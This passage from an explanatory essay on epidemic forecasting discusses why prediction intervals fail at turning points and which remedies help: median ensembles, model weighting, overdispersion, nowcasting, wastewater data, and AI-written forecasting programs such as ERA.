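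In *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026), a European hub reports similar results for its forecasts of doctor visits for flu-like illness and other respiratory infections. Over two winters in 26 countries, its ensemble usually beat the baseline, and its intervals were mostly reliable but tended to be too narrow.

### The winter of 2025–26

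In the most recent American flu season, 34 teams submitted forecasts from 53 models, 39 of which had enough forecasts to be ranked. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) ranked the official ensemble seventh. The ensemble was one of 12 models that beat the baseline in every jurisdiction, but its intervals missed both of the season's major changes, the steep rise in late December and the fall in mid-January.

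CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) gives a likely range of 5,400 to 26,800 admissions for the week ending 27 December. The top of that range is five times the bottom, but Becker's Hospital Review's *When flu season may peak* reported a first count of 33,301 for that week, up from about 19,000 the week before. CDC's final evaluation puts the highest weekly number above 40,000. The forecast was right that admissions would probably increase, which was a useful warning, but a hospital that prepared for the top of the range would still have had too few beds.

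The week ending 27 December was the peak, but hardly anyone recognised it at the time. On 30 December Daniel Kuritzkes, an infectious disease physician in Boston, told NBC News that the curve was "not anywhere close to peaking or leveling off". Other experts expected the peak later in January or in early February.

CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 7, 2026* (2026) describes the trend as stable or uncertain and gives a likely range of 18,100 to 64,300 admissions for the week ending 24 January. A week later, CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 14, 2026* (2026) gives a much lower range of 7,800 to 43,400 for the week ending 31 January, but the upper end is still higher than admissions at the peak. Ranges this wide cover most plausible outcomes, from a rapid decline to a new record, so they are of limited help to a hospital deciding whether to cancel operations.

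Each August, CDC also publishes a much longer-range outlook for the combined burden of flu, COVID-19 and RSV, another common respiratory virus. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports that the overall peak was within the expected range, although the individual diseases didn't behave as the experts had expected. Errors for separate diseases can cancel out in the combined total. Such an outlook can still help a hospital plan how many beds it needs overall, but ordering flu drugs requires an accurate flu forecast.

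### Germany in 2024–25

A German hub had a similar experience a year earlier. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany* (Schienle, 2026) reports on eight models that forecast doctor visits for respiratory infections and hospital admissions for severe ones. Because reports arrived late, the hub first had to estimate the most recent figures, a step called nowcasting. This worked well except in early January, when reporting over the Christmas break made some estimates too high.

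The German forecasts were well calibrated overall, and most models beat simple rules. But many predicted curves that were too flat and turned down too early. For severe infections, they predicted that the decline would begin in late January, about two weeks before it began in mid-February. Forecasters therefore don't always err by extending the current trend, as the American forecasters did in 2025–26 when they missed an early decline.

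### Good averages and bad weeks

Good average coverage is compatible with failure at most of the moments that matter. Suppose a forecaster publishes one interval a week for 40 weeks. In 34 of them the epidemic carries on much as before, and the 95% intervals contain the outcome 98% of the time. In the other six it turns, and they contain it half the time. Average coverage is then

(34 × 0.98 + 6 × 0.5) / 40 ≈ 91%

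which looks nearly right. The slightly excessive coverage in quiet weeks makes up for most of the failures at the turns.

The 95% intervals in the ensemble's forecasts of American deaths contained 90% of outcomes overall. Cramer and colleagues also examined coverage state by state during four waves. In some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, the intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained at least 95%, but only because they were very wide. The central forecasts there were too low while deaths were rising and too high while they were falling.

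Lopez and colleagues found the same bias in case forecasts. They used later estimates of the reproduction number to divide each state's epidemic into rising, peak, falling and low phases, and counted a forecast as predicting an increase if the team gave at least a 75% chance of one. Predictions of an increase were more common for weeks at a peak than for weeks when transmission was still rising, so forecasters often recognised a wave just as it was about to end.

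Forecasting several weeks ahead is difficult partly because growth and decline compound. Suppose a state has 10,000 cases a week and the number has been growing by 40% a week. If this continues, there will be 14,000 next week and about 38,400 in four weeks. If people change their behaviour and cases start falling by 30% a week instead, there will be 7,000 next week and about 2,400 in four weeks. The outcomes differ by a factor of two after one week and 16 after four. A forecaster who can't tell which will happen has to publish a very wide range or choose one outcome and risk being wrong.

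Reporting delays make this worse, and few models predict changes in behaviour. Only three of the 26 models of American cases assumed that people would act differently during the forecast period. Choosing another type of model doesn't seem to solve the problem. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* compares statistical, mechanistic and machine-learning models over ten seasons and finds that none was consistently best.

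Judging forecasters only by their performance at turning points would be a mistake, because a test limited to surges would reward someone who predicted a huge surge every week. Cramer and colleagues raise this objection to their own analysis of the four waves.

Forecasts are more useful in some weeks than in others. When admissions have been steady for a month, a hospital manager can assume that next week will be similar without consulting a model. The manager needs help deciding when to open another ward and when to close it, and those decisions depend on the weeks that are hardest to forecast.

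CDC withdrew its COVID-19 case forecasts in December 2021, after their intervals repeatedly failed during surges. It kept publishing flu forecasts in 2025–26 but warned that they might not predict rapid changes. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) added that accuracy had declined during such changes that season. Keeping the flu forecasts was reasonable, since the ensemble still beat the baseline in every jurisdiction. But the warning doesn't specify how far above or below the range a hospital should plan.

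## What makes the stated ranges more reliable

The better ways to make ranges more reliable are to widen them only where the uncertainty is real, or to use more information to reduce the uncertainty. Widening every range would also raise coverage, but it would make the forecasts less useful.

### Taking the middle of many models

One bad model can't ruin an ensemble's range if the ensemble uses the median of its models' forecasts at each quantile. Suppose five models forecast next week's deaths in a state, and their 97.5% quantiles are 180, 200, 220, 250 and, because of a software error, 40,000. The mean is 8,170, which is too high to be useful. The median is 220, and it would still be 220 if the faulty model had given four million.

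In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) describe how they built the US hub's ensemble. Ohio's data showed a large spike in deaths in mid-February 2021, and a correction a week later spread those deaths over earlier dates. Forecasts made before the correction differed by several orders of magnitude, and an ensemble that took their mean failed badly. The hub had already switched from means to medians in July 2020.

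The median also barely reflects a model that is right when all the others are wrong. In July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only model in the hub to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and its forecast affected the median no more than a high forecast caused by a software error would have.

A median of quantiles can hide disagreement too. If three models give 95% ranges of 5,000 to 7,000, 9,000 to 11,000 and 14,000 to 18,000 cases, the ensemble's range is 9,000 to 11,000, the same as the middle model's. Pooling the three distributions, as McAndrew and Reich did with their experts, gives about 5,300 to 17,500 if each is a normal distribution. The pooled range represents the models' forecasts more fairly, but absurd forecasts can distort it. Ray and colleagues considered removing these first, which is hard because a correct forecast of exponential growth can also look absurd.

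Forecasters could also keep the median and tell users how much the models disagree. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (2025) tested 14 models and six kinds of ensemble on simulated outbreaks, then checked the results on Swedish COVID-19 data. It suggests that the spread among the models can indicate, when a forecast is made, how far to trust the ensemble.

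### How many models are enough

*The influence of ensemble size and composition* (Becker, Sherratt and colleagues, 2026) used a year of forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, Britain and France. For each country, the researchers formed every possible ensemble of two models, three models and so on, leaving out those with too few forecasts. They then compared these ensembles with the ensemble of all available models.

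Larger ensembles had better weighted interval scores (WIS) on average. Most of the improvement came as ensembles grew from two models to four, and with few exceptions, ensembles of at least four beat the baseline. Scores also varied less among larger ensembles, so it mattered less which models an organiser had.

Fox, Kim and colleagues (2024) found much the same in American data in *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*. Going from four to seven models improved flu forecasts by only 2% on average, but cut the spread between the better and worse ensembles by more than half. A health agency that can't know in advance which teams will do well should care more about the smaller spread than the average improvement.

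Becker and colleagues then tried combining only the three, five, eight or ten models with the best scores over the previous four weeks. They updated the selection each week, and either weighted the models equally or gave more weight to the best. Neither approach consistently beat the median of all models. Mixing different types of model had no clear benefit either. Becker and colleagues recommend collecting about four to six models and taking the unweighted median.

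Fox and colleagues were more positive about selecting models. An ensemble of the individually best models beat a random ensemble of the same size 63% of the time, and the combination with the best joint record did so 88% of the time. But four models chosen by their joint record performed only about as well as the hub's full ensemble. Selection may therefore help an agency that can run only a few models, but an agency that already has 20 doesn't need it.

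Selecting models might still help when some are nearly identical or consistently very poor, since the European pool contained no such models. Both studies also relied mainly on overall scores, which reward a better central forecast as well as a better range. Australia's official ensemble contained about three models on average, and all four teams took part only during the first Omicron wave, when the ensemble performed worst. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* therefore draws no conclusion about whether more models would have helped.

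An ensemble isn't always much better than its best member. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) puts the advantage of the US COVID-19 ensemble over the best single model at only 1%. Schienle reports that in Germany's 2024–25 season, the ensemble was among the best forecasts but didn't consistently beat individual models. But Sherratt and colleagues found that the ensemble in Europe scored better than 91% of the individual models' results for deaths and 83% of those for cases. A user who had to choose one model in advance would probably have chosen one that did worse than the ensemble.

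### Why good models don't stay good

Ray and colleagues tested a more flexible way to favour good models. Each model's weight depended on its relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks:

weight ∝ e^(−θ × relative WIS)

All models count equally when θ is 0, but when θ is 5, a model with a relative WIS of 0.8 gets about seven times the weight of one with 1.2. Each week, a computer set θ to the value that would have worked best in the recent past, using the ten best models.

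In tests up to April 2021, the weighted ensemble did better than the unweighted one for both cases and deaths. Ray and colleagues then kept the method unchanged and tested it on new forecasts until March 2022. The weighted ensemble still did better for deaths but did worse for cases.

A few models were consistently good at forecasting deaths, but the best models for forecasting cases kept changing. Karlen-pypm predicted the rise of the Delta wave well and had the best score early on, so the ensemble gave it more weight just before it missed the peak. It kept predicting growth as the wave receded, and a few weeks later it had the worst score of all. Much the same happened with another model in the Omicron wave.

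Limiting any one model to 20% or 30% of the weight greatly improved the case forecasts, and the hub adopted a 30% limit in January 2022. But Ray and colleagues chose that limit after seeing the results, and lower limits slightly reduced the coverage of the 95% ranges. In Europe the weighted method did worse than the plain median for cases and deaths. This may be because many teams there forecast only a few countries, so some countries had forecasts from very few of the ten chosen models.

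None of this fully solved the calibration problem. The American ensembles' distributions still tended to be too low for cases and too narrow for deaths.

### Superspreading and chance

Some ranges are too narrow because the model underestimates the role of chance. About 20% of people infected with the COVID-19 virus cause about 80% of further infections, according to *Disentangling the drivers of heterogeneity in SARS-CoV-2 transmission* (Kucharski, 2026). The study combined British contact surveys with data on viral load and found that this imbalance depends more on how many people someone meets than on how much virus they shed.

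Many simple models instead assume that the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. When the variance is larger, statisticians speak of overdispersion, and they often use a negative binomial distribution, for which

variance = R + R²/k

Spread is more uneven when k is smaller. With an R of 2.5 and a k of 0.3, the most infectious 20% of cases cause 79% of infections, close to the figure for COVID-19. The table compares this with a Poisson model with the same R.

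| | Poisson | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|
| Cases who infect nobody | 8% | 51% |
| Chance that an outbreak starting from one case dies out | 11% | 67% |
| 95% range for the next generation after 10 cases | 16 to 35 | 4 to 62 |
| 95% range for the next generation after 1,000 cases | 2,400 to 2,600 | 2,200 to 2,800 |

With ten cases, the range should be three times as wide. A country whose first few imported cases cause no outbreak may have been lucky, and a sudden early rise in cases may come from one party. *Stochasticity and heterogeneity in the transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2* (2020) reports that early growth is more erratic and large outbreaks are less likely than a Poisson model with the same R0 implies.

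Once there are 1,000 cases, superspreading matters much less, because the cases that infect many people and those that infect few average out. Not knowing whether R is 2 or 3 is then a far bigger problem, because the expected number of cases in the next generation could be anywhere from 2,000 to 3,000. So superspreading can't explain why national forecasts missed the Delta wave.

But reported counts can stay overdispersed for other reasons, such as batches of late test results. If their variance is nine times what a Poisson model assumes, the model's standard error for the growth rate is too small by a factor of three, and its 95% confidence interval contains the true value only 49% of the time. *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number* demonstrates this kind of overconfidence with simulated outbreaks. Any forecast based on an overconfident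 estimate of R is also overconfident.

Allowing for overdispersion seems to make the stated ranges more reliable. Cedar News' *Accounting for Overdispersion Improves Prediction Interval Coverage in Early Outbreak Models* (2026) reports on a comparison of non-linear least squares, Poisson and negative binomial models, each fitted with an exponential curve for early growth and a Gompertz curve for the slowdown. The simulations in *Fitting mechanistic epidemic models to data* suggest that a forecaster needn't know where the extra variation comes from. Models without overdispersion had low coverage, but adding it to either transmission or case reporting was usually enough for reliable short-term forecasts.

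Using the correct distribution for daily counts doesn't make a forecast's ranges reliable if the curve itself is wrong. *Fractional Order or False Memory* (2026) simulated epidemics using a model in which one parameter, the order, governs how strongly the past affects the present. Early data can't determine this parameter precisely. Forecasts based on a single fitted value had 90% ranges that contained only 50% to 60% of daily counts, even though they used the correct negative binomial distribution. Combining models with several values of the order raised this to 87–88%.

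The ranges were still less reliable when forecasts were made longer before the peak. In a version with Poisson noise, the combined forecast's 90% ranges contained the peak 95% of the time with data up to 15 days before the peak, but only 55% of the time with data up to 35 days before.

Differences in how many contacts people have also change the central forecast. In outbreaks of mpox among men who have sex with men, the people with the most partners tend to catch the virus early, so R falls sooner than a standard model predicts. Funk (2026) found that models that allowed for this outperformed the alternatives in simulations and on case data from five cities (*Forecasting of infectious disease epidemics in sexual networks using attenuated renewal processes*).

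### Widening ranges by past errors

Forecasters can measure how much too narrow their ranges are even if they don't know why. *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (2026) measured this for four diseases in Japan. Its 95% ranges for national counts one week ahead contained 83% of outcomes for syphilis, 86% for a dangerous form of E. coli infection, 81% for legionellosis and 92% for amebiasis.

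The model allowed for overdispersion within each prefecture, but it treated the prefectures' errors as independent. If each of 47 prefectures has a typical error of ten cases, the national error is about 69 when the errors are independent and 470 when all prefectures err in the same direction. Public holidays cause shared errors because doctors everywhere report fewer cases. For syphilis, the ranges contained only 41% of outcomes in holiday weeks, compared with 87% in other weeks.

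Multiplying the variance by a factor calculated from earlier forecast errors raised coverage to between 92% and 96%. This is a simple and effective fix for a disease with a long record, but because the factor is based on past errors, it will be too small if the epidemic behaves in a new way. Holiday dates are known in advance, so a model could also expect low counts in those weeks and avoid widening the range for the rest of the year.

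### Correcting late reports

Forecasts also go wrong because the most recent counts are incomplete. Suppose hospitals admit 1,000 patients a week for three weeks, and the agency has so far received all the reports for the oldest week, 90% for the next and 60% for the latest. The data show 1,000, 900 and 600 admissions, and a model that doesn't correct for the missing reports will forecast a steep decline even though admissions are stable.

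Nowcasting corrects this by estimating from past delays how many reports are still to come. If 60% of reports usually arrive within the week, 600 reports imply 1,000 admissions. If that share varies between 50% and 70%, the true number is between about 860 and 1,200. A good forecast includes this uncertainty in its own range instead of starting from exactly 1,000. The correction fails when delays suddenly change, as they did in Germany over the Christmas break.

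Complete reporting may matter more than frequent reporting. *Forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states using reconstructed incidence data* (Nouvellet, 2026) used a statistical method to reconstruct daily cases from weekly totals in 13 American states. Forecasts based on the reconstructed counts were as good as those based on the real daily counts. A short-staffed health department could therefore switch to weekly reports without making this kind of forecast worse.

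### Signals from sewage

Infected people shed the virus into the sewers whether or not they have symptoms or get tested, so wastewater could show a rise in infections before hospital admissions do. *EpiFlow* (Adiga, Chou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether wastewater data improve forecasts of COVID-19 admissions in Virginia, using samples taken once or twice a week at 36 treatment plants from October 2021 to December 2023.

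They first smoothed the measurements, which vary with rainfall, sampling and much else. They then forecast admissions h from the previous two weeks of admissions and of viral activity in wastewater v:

h(t) = c + a₁h(t−1) + a₂h(t−2) + b₁v(t−1) + b₂v(t−2) + error

A matching equation forecasts wastewater levels, so the model can predict admissions several weeks ahead. The researchers re-estimated the coefficients every week from recent data only, because the relationship between wastewater and admissions kept changing. Wastewater often helped to predict admissions during surges, but at other times the link weakened or even reversed.

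Forecasts that included wastewater data were more accurate than those from a standard model that used only past hospital admissions. In critical phases, their ranges also contained the actual outcome 20 percentage points more often. Adding wastewater data is one of the few remedies that seem to help most when forecasts usually fail, and simulated reporting delays didn't eliminate the benefit.

Still, the test covered one state and compared the method with simple statistical models, not with a forecast hub's ensemble. The researchers could identify the surges only afterwards, so a hospital wouldn't know in which weeks to expect the improvement. In the American forecasts of case numbers, wastewater data had given mixed results.

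### Models written by AI

In the 2025–26 flu season, the official FluSight ensemble came seventh. A model from Google came first, according to the September announcement *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* (Shamsi, 2026). CDC (2026) lists Google's entry among the forecasts it received in February, so the model was making predictions during the season rather than in hindsight.

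Google's ERA system uses a language model to write forecasting programs. It scores each program on past data and uses a tree search to decide which ones to develop further. It can also combine ideas from existing models. Such a system tries far more variations than the few dozen a research team might try by hand in the same time.

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) tested an AI system called ERA on forecasting American COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season. For each forecasting period, ERA chose a model using the preceding six weeks of data. Its average weighted interval score (WIS), for which lower is better, was 26, about 10% better than the official ensemble's 29. In a separate test over three forecast dates, 14 strategies beat the official ensemble, and ten of those recombined earlier models.

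The COVID-19 result is weaker evidence than the flu ranking because the test was retrospective. It used data available on 1 May 2025, when many of the winter's figures had probably been corrected, while the hub's teams had to work with the first reports. Ray and colleagues warn that revised data can give a method a substantial advantage. The test also covered only three forecast dates, which is very few even with 52 places and four horizons for each, because all the places may be in the same wave.

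The flu result doesn't have these problems, but it covers only one season. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that models' performance varied from season to season, and the top model of 39 may have ranked first partly by chance. The forecasts of American COVID-19 deaths also showed that a model can rank well and still give unreliable ranges.

### Starting without a record

Forecasters have years of data on seasonal flu, so they can compare models over many winters, measure how late hospitals report and see how often the outcome fell outside their ranges. With a new virus, an AI system would have no earlier waves to test its programs on.

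Some remedies are available from the first day. A hub can take the median of several models, and a forecaster can borrow a plausible k from a related disease, though borrowing the serial interval from SARS shows that this can mislead. Other remedies take time, such as the American hub's weighting method, which used 12 weeks of past forecasts. Even if teams had started forecasting on 31 December 2019, the day Wuhan announced its first cases, they would not have had 12 weeks of results until 24 March, four days after the deadline of the 200,000-case question.
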